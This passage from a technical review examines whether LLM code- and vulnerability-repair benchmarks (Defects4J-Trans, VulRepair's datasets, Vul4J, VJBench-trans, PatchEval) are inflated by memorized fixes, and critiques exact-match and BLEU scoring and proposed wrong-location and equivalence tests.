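| System | Defects4J | Defects4J-Trans | Change |
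|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRepair | 313 | 289 | −8% |
| ReinFix | 236 | 200 | −15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 157 | 97 | −38% |

(Another table in the paper implies 146 original fixes for DeepSeek-V3 alone, which would make its fall 34%.)

The paper argues that CausalRepair's performance is unlikely to come solely from memorization, which is probably true. It also makes the stronger claim that contamination is unlikely to have affected the results significantly, but the evidence does not support this.

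Part of the argument is that Defects4J-Trans came out in October 2024, after DeepSeek-V3's training cutoff, but only the rewritten code was new. The bugs and their fixes had been public for years, and a model that remembers a fix may only need to change the variable names.

The 8% fall does not rule out a large amount of recall either, because recalled fixes may survive the rewriting. Kong, Xie and Liu's mutation test suggests that many do. As a rough illustration, if 82% of recalled fixes survive, as in their GPT-3.5 result, and all 24 of CausalRepair's lost fixes were recalled, those 24 would be 18% of the recalled fixes. That implies about 130 recalled fixes among the original 313. This is not an estimate, because the two tests used different models and different types of change.

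DeepSeek-V3 alone lost 38% of its fixes when the code was rewritten, while CausalRepair, which uses the same model and so has the same memorized data, lost only 8%. The extra information CausalRepair gives the model clearly helps it cope with rewritten code. This information may make the cause of the bug easier to work out, or it may provide other cues for a fix the model has memorized, such as the failing test, which could itself be in the training data.

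*CausalRepair* also reports results on newer bugs collected by Yin and colleagues. The system fixed 31 of the 44 bugs from after October 2021 and 21 of the 29 from after March 2023. Both rates are above 70%, compared with 65% on Defects4J. Yin and colleagues chose those dates to suit older models, so DeepSeek-V3 may well have trained on the fixes. If it could not have seen them, these results would be stronger evidence than those from the rewritten benchmark. The samples are also small. On the set of 44, *DynaFix* reports a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to 25 percentage points for its advantage over ReinFix.

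### Separating lost recall from added difficulty

A drop in performance on rewritten code is hard to interpret because the rewriting may have made the code more difficult. De Koning and colleagues report that Li and colleagues attributed the drops they saw to a lack of robustness. *HEJ-Robust* (Yang, 2026) also tests robustness, applying eight similar rewrites to small bugs planted by hand. No project history contains an upstream patch for these bugs, so a drop there would be hard to attribute to a model's reliance on recalling one.

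De Koning and colleagues tried to limit the difficulty by using only rewrites that human raters had found natural in earlier research. The Lang-43 example shows that this does not entirely work. `null == resultBuffer` is valid Java, but most programmers would write `resultBuffer == null`. The new function name is arguably misleading, since the method reads quoted text and "escaped" means something else. Each change is minor, but the rewritten method contains many of them.

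Several of the study's results are better explained by the rewritten code being harder to repair than by models failing to recall the old fix. Llama 3.1 had by far the largest drop, although Ramos and colleagues saw only limited signs of leakage in that model family. For Claude and GPT-4o, the rewrite most consistently linked to drops was nesting `else if`, which complicates the code's structure. Renaming alone rarely hurt any model except Gemma, though it should have done more damage if models recognized bugs mainly by the names in the code.

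Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025), a study of bug detection, used published rewriting tools, and a manual check of samples still found 23 incorrect transformations. In Lang-43, for example, if the tool had left out the extra `index += 1` before `continue`, the new loop would have kept finding the same pair of quotes and filled up the memory, much like the original bug. De Koning and colleagues tested their tool and inspected samples of its output, which makes such errors less likely but does not rule them out.

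De Koning's thesis proposes an experiment to separate the two explanations. Researchers would train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the benchmark, then test both on the original and rewritten bugs. If the rewritten bugs are harder to fix, both models should do worse on them, whereas lost recall can affect only the model trained on the fixes.

Here is how the results might look, with invented numbers:

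| Model | Original | Rewritten | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the fixes | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Trained without them | 45% | 41% | 4 points |

The second model's 4-point fall measures the difficulty that rewriting added. The first model fell 10 points, and the other 6 are recall that the rewriting removed. The first model still leads by 9 points on the rewritten bugs. Testing only the first model would show the 10-point fall, but not how much of it came from added difficulty and how much from lost recall, or that the model keeps a 9-point lead.

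Both models should train on the faulty versions of the files, but only the first should also train on the fixes. If the second model didn't train on the faulty files, the first model's advantage would include its general familiarity with the projects. The researchers would also need to keep other copies of the fixes, such as those in later versions of the same projects, out of the second model's training data.

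Training two large models would be expensive. A cheaper study could use a model with public training data and divide the bugs by whether that data contains the faulty or the fixed code. *Model See Model Do* (2026) checks which version of a piece of code was in The Stack v2, then compares which version models prefer. Researchers could rewrite the code for bugs in both groups and see whether the success rate falls further where the fix was in the training data. The groups would not be random, since widely copied code is more likely to be in the dataset and may also be easier to repair. Matching the bugs by length and original success rate would remove some of that difference.

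## Vulnerability repair scored by exact match with the developer's patch

The Defects4J studies used tests to decide whether a patch worked, then checked whether the model had recalled it. One line of research on vulnerability repair used no tests and counted a repair as correct only if it was identical to the developers' patch. Such a benchmark gives full credit for a recalled patch but rejects any different fix, even if it works.

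Researchers used exact match because working PoCs and tests are hard to assemble for thousands of vulnerabilities. Pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions are much easier to collect, because a script can follow the links from CVE entries to the fixing commits.

### VRepair, VulRepair and their successors

The systems in this line are small language models fine-tuned for repair on such pairs. VRepair, an early example from 2021, was trained first on a large set of general bug fixes and then on a much smaller set of vulnerability fixes in C.

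The task is narrower than in most later benchmarks. The model receives a single function, a label for the type of vulnerability, and markers around the code that needs to change, so it doesn't have to find the fault. It outputs the new code with three tokens of context on each side, so an exact match may involve only a dozen or so tokens.

In *VulRepair*, Fu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) started from CodeT5, a model already trained on 8.35 million functions. They fine-tuned and tested it on 8,482 fixes from the Big-Vul and CVEfixes collections. VulRepair achieved a "perfect prediction" rate of 44%, compared with 23% for VRepair. A prediction counted as perfect if any of up to 50 candidates for a function exactly matched the developer's patch. Fu and colleagues concluded that VulRepair could accurately repair 745 of the 1,706 vulnerabilities in the test set.

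Scores for later systems are hard to compare. VQM, from some of the same researchers, reached 45% with five candidates. VulMaster, which also uses the function's syntax tree and examples of similar fixes, reached only 20%, but VulRepair scored 16.8% in the same comparison. That comparison used VulRepair's dataset after removing duplicates, which had made up 60% of it.

### Exact match, BLEU and CodeBLEU

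Exact match is 1 if the output matches the reference patch character for character and 0 otherwise. A system's score is the share of test samples with a 1.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, gives partial credit for shared sequences of tokens. Let pₙ be the share of n-token sequences in the model's patch that also appear in the reference patch. The usual version combines sequences of one to four tokens:

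BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for patches shorter than the reference patch. It is 1 if the model's patch is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference patch and c is the length of the model's patch.

CodeBLEU adapts this to code by adding three more parts:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weighted + γ × Match_syntax + δ × Match_dataflow

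- BLEU is the score defined above.
- BLEU_weighted is a similar score that gives keywords such as `if` and `return` more weight than other tokens.
- Match_syntax is the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the model's code. A syntax tree represents how expressions and statements nest inside each other.
- Match_dataflow is the share of the reference's data-flow links that also occur in the model's code. A data-flow link records which variable gets its value from which other one.

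The four weights add up to 1, and by default each is 0.25. (DiffBLEU, a later relative, applies BLEU to diffs.)

An invented example shows how these scores can go wrong. A function copies `len` bytes into a buffer that holds `size` bytes, without checking that they fit. The developers added one line, and three models each propose a patch:

```
developers   if (len > size) return -1;
patch A      if (len > size) return -1;
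patch B      if (size < len) return -1;
patch C      if (len < size) return -1;
```

Patch A is a verbatim copy of the developer's patch. Patch B is the same check with its two sides swapped, so it works equally well. Patch C reverses the comparison, so it rejects most harmless input and accepts all input that overflows the buffer.

Each line has nine tokens if `-1` counts as one, so there is no length penalty. These are the shares of matching sequences:

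| Patch | Works? | Exact match | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 9/9 | 8/8 | 7/7 | 6/6 | 1.00 |
| B | yes | 0 | 8/9 | 4/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0.38 |
| C | no | 0 | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.60 |

A copy of the developer's patch scores highest under both metrics, whether the model worked it out or recalled it. Exact match gives zero to both patch B, which is a valid alternative, and patch C, which is dangerous. BLEU ranks patch C well above patch B because patch C differs from the reference by one token, while patch B has three tokens out of place.

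CodeBLEU still wrongly ranks patch C above patch B, though by a smaller margin. The two patches contain the same keywords and have the same syntactic structure, and neither assigns a value to a variable, so none of the three parts CodeBLEU adds gives patch B an advantage.

BLEU scores are also hard to compare between papers. The VulMaster paper reported a BLEU of 29.3, calculated by pooling all the outputs as one text. In *Rethinking the Capability of Fine-Tuned Language Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Han, Kwak and colleagues (2026) retrained the system and got 59.8 by averaging the scores of individual samples, although its exact-match score hardly changed.

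### Test samples that were also in the training set

Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, became suspicious of VulRepair's results when they looked at individual repairs. Some repairs required information found only in the repaired code, which the model should not have seen.

Yadav and Wilson found that 796 of the 1,615 distinct samples in the test set were also in the training set, mainly because the data combined Big-Vul and CVEfixes, which contain many of the same fixes. When they ignored the vulnerability-type labels, which sometimes differed between two copies of the same code, the overlap rose to 923 of 1,595.

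They then retrained VulRepair without the duplicates, averaging six training runs for each result. With the original data, it scored 40.4%, close to the published 44%. Removing the shared samples from the training set reduced the score to 8.9%. Removing them from the test set instead gave a higher score, 13.2%, probably because the model had more data to learn from. Three other models retrained the same way lost at least as large a share of their scores.

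These numbers also give a rough estimate of how often VulRepair reproduced a fix it had been trained on. If it solved 13% of the 819 unseen test samples in the original set-up, it must have solved about two-thirds of the rest to reach 40.4% overall. Even with 50 attempts, then, it apparently failed to reproduce about a third of the exact fixes it had recently been trained on. A model's failure to match a fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix was not in its training data.

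### Fixes from the same commit

The data Han and colleagues examined had already been deduplicated for VulMaster, but related fixes remained. Developers often repair several functions in one commit by making the same change in each. If a random split puts one of these functions in the training set and another in the test set, the model can reuse the first fix. Han and colleagues show an example from CVE-2015-8631, where VulRepair and VulMaster both produced an exact match for one function after training on another from the same commit.

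Of VulRepair's 295 exact matches, 253 (86%) had a training sample from the same commit, as did 291 of VulMaster's 330 (88%). These percentages are less conclusive than they look, because the paper does not report how many of the test samples that the models failed on also had a training sample from the same commit. If most of them did, a high rate among the exact matches would be expected.

A second experiment provides better evidence. Han and colleagues split the data by date, so that all the training fixes came before the test fixes, and kept the sets the same size. They then retrained both models:

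| Score (%) | VulRepair, random split | VulRepair, split by date | VulMaster, random split | VulMaster, split by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 18.30 | 4.96 | 20.47 | 5.15 |
| BLEU | 56.60 | 46.50 | 59.81 | 50.62 |
| CodeBLEU | 55.57 | 47.36 | 58.25 | 50.84 |

Both models lost about three-quarters of their exact matches. Overlap may not explain the whole loss, since newer vulnerabilities may come from different projects or be of different types. But a repair tool in practice also has to learn from old fixes and handle new vulnerabilities, so 5% is the better forecast whatever the cause.

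BLEU and CodeBLEU fell by less than a fifth. A patch can get a fairly high BLEU score just by repeating the surrounding code and adding something that looks like a check, which is much easier than getting the fix exactly right. If the paper had reported only BLEU, the effect of the overlap would have seemed modest.

### Rewriting the vulnerable code

Han and colleagues also applied nine behaviour-preserving rewrites to the original test sets. They included a third system, VulAdvisor, which gives the model a written suggestion for the repair along with the code. (Han and colleagues used the dataset's reference suggestions, which probably makes VulAdvisor's task easier.) These are the exact-match scores for five of the rewrites:

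| Rewrite | VulRepair | VulMaster | VulAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.30% | 20.47% | 23.33% |
| Random names for the parameters | 11.97% | 12.47% | 15.24% |
| New name for the function | 13.83% | 15.82% | 18.27% |
| Code added that never runs | 13.46% | 15.14% | 15.68% |
| Body moved to a separate function | 12.34% | 14.08% | 17.35% |
| Comment added | 14.70% | 16.19% | 18.22% |

Each model lost about a quarter of its exact matches on average across the nine rewrites. De Koning and colleagues tested commercial models on rewritten Defects4J bugs and found that the models lost only 5 to 10% of their successes, though under a different scoring method.

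Han and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on memorized token sequences. This fits the overlap results, because the rewrites make a test function look less like its companion in the training set. Renaming the parameters hurt VulRepair and VulMaster the most, which is expected if the names helped the models find the fix to copy.

Part of the loss may have other explanations. The training data for VulRepair and VulMaster contained no comments, so even a harmless comment was unfamiliar input. In Yadav and Wilson's set-up, VulRepair read at most 512 tokens, and if the same limit applied here, added code could have pushed relevant lines past it. Adding a comment, adding training code as a comment and reordering the parameters also all left VulRepair at exactly 14.70%. Three unrelated changes would be unlikely to have the same effect by chance, so something in the rewriting process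 itself may have reduced the number of matches.

### Scoring the same models with tests

To find out what the models could repair, Han and colleagues built L-AVRBench, a set of 70 vulnerabilities in 15 C and C++ projects. Each has a PoC, the project's own tests and an upstream patch that changes a single function. The models' usual output could not be tested because it included only three tokens of context, often too few to show where a change belongs. So Han and colleagues retrained the models to write more context, which lowered their exact-match scores by two or three points. They also removed the 70 CVEs from the fine-tuning data.

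Each model wrote 36 patches per vulnerability, for a total of 7,560. Only 131 stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests, and only four of those were exact matches, all by VulRepair for the same flaw in libtiff, an image library. Han and colleagues then reviewed the 131 patches by hand. This is how many of the 70 vulnerabilities each model would be credited with under each method:

| Model | Exact match | Tests | Tests and manual review |
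|---|---|---|---|
| VulRepair | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| VulMaster | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| VulAdvisor | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Exact match ranks VulRepair first, although the reviewers judged that VulMaster repaired twice as many vulnerabilities. The projects' tests rank those two correctly but accept far too many patches. Most of the patches the reviewers rejected removed the vulnerability by breaking something the function was supposed to do, which the tests did not detect.

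BLEU and CodeBLEU scores did little to distinguish patches that passed the tests from those that failed. Han and colleagues plotted the scores of both groups, and the distributions overlapped substantially.

Exact match misses many repairs, such as VulMaster's successful patch for another libtiff flaw. The developers' patch compared a state variable with `PLSTATE_INIT`, a constant that another file defines as 1. VulMaster's input was only the function, which didn't include the constant's name. It generated `if (sp->state == 0)`, which is a sound check because the variable can only be 0 or 1 at that point.

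Han and colleagues found that 70% of the fixes in the combined Big-Vul and CVEfixes data use a variable or function from outside the code given to the model. Some of those names are easy to guess, such as the name of a standard library function for freeing memory. But a model can hardly produce an exact match for a fix that uses a project-specific name like `PLSTATE_INIT` unless that name was in its training data. For such fixes, exact match favours models that have memorized the project's code over models that reason well from the function alone.

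### Fine-tuning data and pretraining data

A copied patch can come from the fine-tuning data, which teaches the model the repair task, or from the much larger pretraining data, which teaches it about code in general. Usually only the fine-tuning data is easy to check, because researchers who fine-tune a model have both the training and test sets and can compare the samples' text and source commits. They can compare commits only if the dataset records them. VulAdvisor's dataset doesn't, so Han and colleagues couldn't include it in the split by date.

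Some systems are trained on general bug fixes at an intermediate stage, and overlap can occur there too. Yadav and Wilson found that the bug-fix data used to prepare VQM contained 511 entries from its vulnerability test set. Almost every sample in the bug-fix validation set, which is supposed to show when a model starts to overfit, was also in the bug-fix training set.

None of these checks covers pretraining. Splitting the fixes by date ensures that VulRepair is fine-tuned only on older ones, but CodeT5 may have learned the repaired functions during pretraining. Removing the 70 L-AVRBench vulnerabilities from the fine-tuning set has the same limitation. The low scores do restrict the possible effect of pretraining. If VulRepair matched the developers' patches for 5% of the later fixes, verbatim recall from pretraining can explain at most that 5%.

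Pretraining clearly improved the scores, but it is less certain why. Fu and colleagues found that it raised perfect prediction by 30 to 38 percentage points on the test set with the duplicates, so part of the gain could have come from the model getting better at copying fine-tuning samples. Yadav and Wilson trained VulRepair on a large set of bug fixes before fine-tuning it on their cleaned data, and its score rose from 10.3% to 18.7%. Either general practice at fixing bugs or the presence of some test fixes in the larger set would explain that increase.

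Commercial models are even harder to check because their training data is usually secret. In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested ten large models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on CVEs from 2015 to 2025. When they gave a model an example of a similar repair, they chose one that was older than the vulnerability being fixed. But they acknowledge that they can't rule out that the models saw the CVEs or their patches in pretraining.

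### Unrelated edits in the reference patch

Wei and colleagues object to similarity scores partly for the reasons already shown. They also note that many upstream patches include unrelated edits, such as code cleanup or new features. A model that makes only the necessary change scores lower for omitting these edits, even though it wasn't asked to make them.

PatchEval, a benchmark of 1,000 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, tries to remove unneeded lines from its reference patches. Four security researchers compared each commit with the CVE description and kept only the lines needed to remove the vulnerability. Eight senior experts then reviewed the results and had 103 patches revised, which suggests that even specialists find it hard to say exactly which lines make up a fix.

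Trimming makes the comparison fairer, but exact match still rejects valid patches that differ from the developers' fix. Wei and colleagues asked language models to judge whether a patch was equivalent to that fix, but the models overlooked grammar errors and superficial similarity misled them. The team therefore relies mainly on PoCs and tests, which they could set up for only 230 of the 1,000 vulnerabilities. By that standard, the best system repaired 53 of the 230 (23%).

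For the other 770 vulnerabilities, PatchEval's only automatic check is comparison with the developers' fix. If that fix is correct, an exact match is correct too, so the exact-match rate still has some use as a minimum for the share of vulnerabilities a system repaired. Judging by L-AVRBench, that minimum is very low.

Similarity scores can also help to find recalled patches, because an unrelated edit can be as strong a sign of recall as the distinctive comment in the earlier Bayesian example. Suppose the developers fixed an overflow and, in the same commit, reworded an error message elsewhere in the function. A model that has never seen the commit might well write the same overflow check, but it is unlikely to choose the same new wording. (In VulRepair's format, the markers would show the model that the message needs to change, but not the new wording.) A benchmark that keeps both the full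 and trimmed versions of the reference patch can therefore use the trimmed one to judge the repair and the discarded edits to look for recall.

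## Vul4J: altered code and a wrong bug location

Vul4J, published in 2022, is a set of 79 vulnerabilities from 51 open-source Java projects. Unlike the function pairs used for VulRepair, its entries can be run. Each contains the vulnerable code, the developers' fix and at least one PoC written as an ordinary Java unit test. Where a project had no such test, one was written for Vul4J from the exploit steps in the CVE report.

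Many of the fixes in Vul4J had been public for years before anyone tested language models on the vulnerabilities. Researchers have checked whether models reproduce these fixes from their training data by rewriting the code, marking the wrong line as faulty, and comparing results on real and artificial vulnerabilities.

### VJBench-trans

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared 13 repair systems on Vul4J in *How Effective Are Neural Networks for Fixing Security Vulnerabilities*. Some of the systems can change only one continuous block of code, which limited the test to 39 of the 79 vulnerabilities. Four of those did not compile or could not be reproduced, leaving 35. The researchers added 15 vulnerabilities from VJBench, their own new set, for a total of 50. Such sets are slow to build. The researchers began with 933 vulnerabilities in Java projects and could reproduce only 42 that had a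 suitable fix and test.

They then rewrote each of the 50 in three ways. The first version replaces the project's own names with synonyms, the second changes the structure of the code, and the third does both. Structural changes included splitting chains of method calls into separate statements. The 150 rewritten versions form VJBench-trans. They searched GitHub and Google and found no public copies of the rewritten functions.

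Every system received the exact location of the faulty lines and produced ten patches per vulnerability. A patch counted as correct if it passed the tests and a reviewer found it equivalent to the developers' fix. Codex samples its answers at random, so its figures are averages over 25 runs. These are the numbers of vulnerabilities fixed, out of 50:

| System | Original | Renamed | Restructured | Both |
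|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 10.2 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| InCoder, fine-tuned | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| CodeGen, fine-tuned | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| CodeT5, fine-tuned | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| InCoder | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PLBART, fine-tuned | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The other seven systems each fixed at most two of the original vulnerabilities. None of the 13 did better on the fully rewritten code, so the rewriting probably had a real effect. But the counts are too small to measure that effect well. Fine-tuned InCoder fell from nine fixes to four, and even if it lost five and gained none, the p-value is about 0.06.

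No system fixed Vul4J-30 in its original form, where the code that needs a call to `trim()` sits inside a complicated `if` condition. After restructuring moved that code into its own statement, all four fine-tuned models fixed it. Fine-tuned PLBART's total still stayed at four, so it must have failed on at least one vulnerability that it had fixed in its original form.

As with Defects4J, a system that fixed the original code may fail on the rewritten version only because that version is harder. Fixing the vulnerability Halo-1 requires a call to `normalize()`, which removes redundant parts such as `..` from a file path. The original function already calls `normalize()` on another path, so a model could copy the pattern. Restructuring moves that call to a separate line, where the parallel is less obvious. Three systems fixed the original, but only Codex fixed the fully rewritten version. The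 other two could have failed because the pattern was harder to notice, rather than because the changes kept them from recalling a memorized patch.

Codex lost only 15% of its fixes on the fully rewritten code. As with Defects4J-Trans, the rewritten code still needs the original fix, so Wu and colleagues go too far when they take this as proof that Codex can repair vulnerabilities it has not seen. Codex lost two fixes after renaming and almost none after restructuring, which is consistent with it remembering fixes and having to adapt them to new names. The pattern is equally consistent with clear names helping a model to understand code.

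*LLMSecCode* (2024), a later test suite for secure coding, also runs models on both the original and the fully rewritten code. By then only 46 of the vulnerabilities were usable, because some could no longer be reproduced and others lacked documentation.

### Three "invisible hands"

Camporese and Massacci suspect that results like Codex's owe a lot to recall. They point out that traditional repair tools produced at most five correct patches on Vul4J, while Codex fixed ten vulnerabilities and later language models fixed up to 14. However, the Codex figure includes VJBench, and Codex averaged only 6.2 on Vul4J alone, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Camporese and Massacci blame three "invisible hands" that work together.

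Three things can help a model reproduce an upstream patch: fixes leaked into its training data, the exact bug location, and a prompt that turns repair into code completion. Researchers supply the location so that they can judge patch writing separately from bug finding. That is reasonable in itself, but it becomes a problem when they also cut out the faulty lines and ask the model to fill the gap. If the model has seen the repaired function in training, it only needs to continue a familiar text, and the gap shows it exactly where to do so.

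Wu and colleagues' set-up had all of these features. They tried Codex with the faulty lines included as a comment and with those lines left out, and reported the second version because it scored higher. Codex therefore produced its 10.2 fixes without seeing the code it was supposed to repair. The surrounding lines often show what belongs in the gap, but leaving out the faulty code still makes the task closer to reciting a known fix than to diagnosing the bug.

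### Marking the wrong line

Camporese and Massacci propose removing these advantages by giving the model a wrong bug location. Their paper is a plan for a study, and no results appear to have been published by October 2026.

The plan uses vulnerabilities from Vul4J and VJBench that lie within a single function, along with rewritten versions of them. The model receives the whole function, with the comment `// BUG` at the end of a line to mark the supposed fault. The researchers move the comment two, four or eight lines up or down, which gives up to six false locations per vulnerability. The model has to return the whole function, because a wrong marker would make success impossible if it could rewrite only the marked line, as in Wu and colleagues' set-up. Other prompts leave out the marker or add a description of the vulnerability. The models are GPT-3.5, OpenAI's o4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter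 version of DeepSeek R1, plus older models that predate VJBench's release.

Camporese and Massacci contrast an "ideal" model with a "cheater". The ideal model tries to repair the line it is given, so with a false location it will rarely produce a correct patch, and even more rarely the developers' own. The cheater ignores the given location and writes the fix it has memorized. As with the heavy mutations that Kong, Xie and Liu applied to Defects4J, the test relies on an outcome that would be unlikely without memorization.

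They also consider that a wrong marker might keep a model that has memorized the fix from recognizing the code and reproducing the fix. In that case, any wrong marker should lower scores by about the same amount. Either way, they expect equivalent scores for offsets of two, four and eight lines.

### Why the plan needs equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test cannot show that two scores are equivalent. It tests whether the data contradict the assumption that the scores are equal. If the data do not, the scores may be equal, or the sample may be too small to reveal a difference.

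Suppose a model fixes 20 of 50 vulnerabilities with a small offset and 15 of 50 with a large one (invented numbers). The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 29 points. This difference is not statistically significant, but the larger offset could still have lowered the fix rate by nearly 30 points.

Camporese and Massacci compare their task to showing that a generic drug works as well as the branded one. They plan to use two one-sided tests, known as TOST. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If d is the true difference between the two scores, the tests try to reject two hypotheses:

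- d ≤ −δ (the first score is lower by at least the margin)
- d ≥ δ (the first score is higher by at least the margin)

If the data reject both hypotheses, d lies between −δ and δ, and the scores count as equivalent. The test requires evidence for equivalence rather than for a difference, so a small sample makes equivalence harder to conclude instead of easier.

At a 5% significance level, passing both tests means that the 90% confidence interval fits entirely inside the margin. The plan does not specify a margin. If it were 10 percentage points, 50 vulnerabilities could easily be too few. Even if the model fixed exactly 20 of 50 with each offset, the 90% interval would run from about −16 to 16 points when the two groups are treated as independent, and the test would fail.

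Comparing results vulnerability by vulnerability would help. If the model fixed the same ones both times except for two gained and two lost, the interval would shrink to about ±7 points. The plan instead specifies the Mann-Whitney test, which treats the two groups as separate samples. Testing several prompts and models will add data, but repeated results on the same 50 or so vulnerabilities are not independent.

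### A second model as reviewer

The researchers plan to give each patch and the original input to a second language model before running any tests. That model is to output TRUE if the patch removes the vulnerability and keeps the function working, and FALSE otherwise. They will then test the patch, and two people will inspect a random sample of 96 patches that pass, which gives a margin of error of 10 points.

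Camporese and Massacci expect a reviewer that has memorized the fixes to judge correct patches more accurately than wrong patches that pass the tests. But a competent reviewer with no memory of the fixes could show the same pattern, because a wrong patch that passes the tests is also more likely to fool a careful reader. The human inspection may be more useful for detecting recall, since it also records whether the model's explanation is right. In the Lang-43 case, the mismatch between Claude's reasoning and its patch pointed to memory.

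### A cast and a curly bracket

The plan includes one worked example, a method called `toFloatArray`. It creates an array, loops over a list of objects to fill the array with their numerical values, and returns it. Three of its lines matter here:

```
line 2    {
line 6    retval[i] = ((COSNumber)getObject( i )).floatValue();
line 8    return retval;
```

The flaw is on line 6. `(COSNumber)` is a cast, which tells Java to treat the object as a number. If a malicious file puts something else in the list, the cast fails and the program throws an exception. Camporese and Massacci gave GPT-3.5 this function but marked line 2, which contains only a curly bracket, as the location of the flaw. GPT-3.5 still produced the developers' fix, and the researchers ask how likely that would be without memorization.

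GPT-3.5 could probably find the flaw from the code itself, even with the wrong location marked. The method has nine lines, several of which are only brackets, and the prompt indicates that one of them contains a vulnerability. A cast without a type check is a well-known mistake in Java, and nothing else in the method looks as suspicious. A programmer who was told that the bug was in the bracket would assume a slip and look nearby. GPT-3.5's explanations are consistent with this, since they attribute the bug to the assumption that every object is a `COSNumber`, even though the marker is above the flaw.

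The details of the patch could be better evidence than its location. The type check is the obvious repair, but the patch must also handle an object that is not a number. It could store zero, store a special "not a number" value or throw a clearer exception. A match on an unusual choice would be stronger evidence than a match on the check.

GPT-3.5 failed when the marker was on line 8, `return retval;`. Its answer described the flaw as returning a reference to an internal array that outside code could modify. That is a real type of flaw, but this method doesn't have it, because line 3 creates a new array on each call. A model that ignored the marker and recited the fix should have succeeded here too. Camporese and Massacci predict worse results for markers below the flaw, because a model relying on memory can continue from an earlier line with the code it remembers. A simpler explanation is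 that the model can find a plausible fault in a `return` statement but not in a bracket, so it looks elsewhere when the marker is on a bracket.

A control experiment would show how surprising the bracket result is. The researchers could put the same unsafe cast into newly written methods of similar length, mark a bracket in each, and count how often the model repairs the cast. If the model usually repairs it, the `toFloatArray` result is weak evidence of recall.

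### Wrong locations in other studies

Wei and colleagues were not studying recall, but their results give some idea of how a false location affects repair. They gave three leading models different location hints on PatchEval. The models repaired an average of 46.3 vulnerabilities without a hint, 54.3 with the precise line and 42.7 with an imprecise one. The imprecise hint therefore led to fewer than four fewer repairs than no hint. The models clearly used the location, since about a fifth of the repairs they made with the precise line were lost with the imprecise one. The remaining repairs could be recalled fixes, or the models could have found the flaws themselves.

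In *Well Begun is Half Done*, the tool that chose where LoopRepair should work picked the right function for only 22 of 40 vulnerabilities, but LoopRepair still produced plausible patches for some of the rest. A patch in a function that the developers never touched cannot be a copy of their fix, so passing the tests despite a wrong location does not by itself indicate recall. The plan for the misplaced-marker experiment first measures how many patches pass the tests, but the informative count would be how many match the developers' patches.

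### Real vulnerabilities and artificial variants

Help Net Security's *LLM vulnerability patching skills remain limited* (2025) reported that language models fixed 8 of 15 real Vul4J vulnerabilities but only 10 of 41 artificial variants. It attributed the gap partly to familiarity, because the real cases followed patterns common in training data and the artificial variants broke them.

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the report, provides much less evidence about familiarity. It did not check any training data or measure how predictable the code was to the models. It tested 14 models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, most of them now old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model received one vulnerable function and had one attempt to fix it. A patch succeeded if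 it compiled and passed the PoCs, so one that stopped the attack by breaking the function might also have counted.

All 14 models had a higher success rate on the real vulnerabilities than on the variants. Mistral's 8x7B model fixed 7 of the 15 real vulnerabilities and 7 of the 41 variants, while GPT-4o fixed 5 real ones and 2 variants. The 8 and 10 in the headline comparison are the numbers of vulnerabilities that at least one model fixed.

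The variants are not rewritten versions of the vulnerable code, as in VJBench-trans. An earlier study used a small language model to make changes to code and kept those that caused the same test failures as the original vulnerability. In both of the examples that Garg and colleagues show, the change disables the developers' fix. CVE-2018-1000850, for instance, let an attacker put `..` into a web address to reach restricted directories. The developers added a check on the finished address, and the variant applies the same check to the wrong variable:

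```
developers' fix      PATH_TRAVERSAL.matcher(newRelativeUrl)
artificial variant   PATH_TRAVERSAL.matcher(name)
```

The developers' repaired function is a correct answer to both tasks, so a model that had memorized it could pass either one by writing it out. This kind of recall would produce no gap between the tasks. A gap could arise if the models had learned to associate the original vulnerable function with its fix, perhaps from a commit, and the variant failed to trigger that association. But the variants may also just be harder, since a missing check is easier to notice than one that tests the wrong variable.

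The uneven number of variants per vulnerability also widens the gap. Three of the 15 vulnerabilities account for 23 of the 41 variants, and no model appears to have fixed those three or any of their variants. One of them, CVE-2017-5662, requires a change to the project's build file as well as the code, which a model that can return only one function cannot make. Without these three, the success rates are 8 of 12 for real vulnerabilities (67%) and 10 of 18 for variants (56%). The difference falls from 29 percentage points to 11, which chance could easily produce in samples this small.

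The study's best evidence of recall is a single case that does not depend on the variants. CVE-2013-5960 is a flaw in the security library ESAPI that let attackers tamper with encrypted data. The developers switched the cipher setting from `AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding` to `AES/GCM/NoPadding`, a mode that detects tampering, and set the authentication tag length to 128 bits. According to Garg and colleagues, all 14 models reproduced exactly those two lines, although the prompt did not specify the type of vulnerability.

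Fourteen identical answers suggest recall, but they aren't independent evidence of it, because models trained on the same security guides could all make both edits. Moving from CBC to GCM is standard advice, `AES/GCM/NoPadding` is the usual Java name for the mode, and 128 bits is its usual tag length. Shared training could also explain the answers from the two Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, which have less room to memorize one library's patch. Testing the models on a new encryption function with the same two weaknesses would show how often they make those edits when there is no published fix to recall.

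## SEC-bench: how closely agents' patches resemble the developers'

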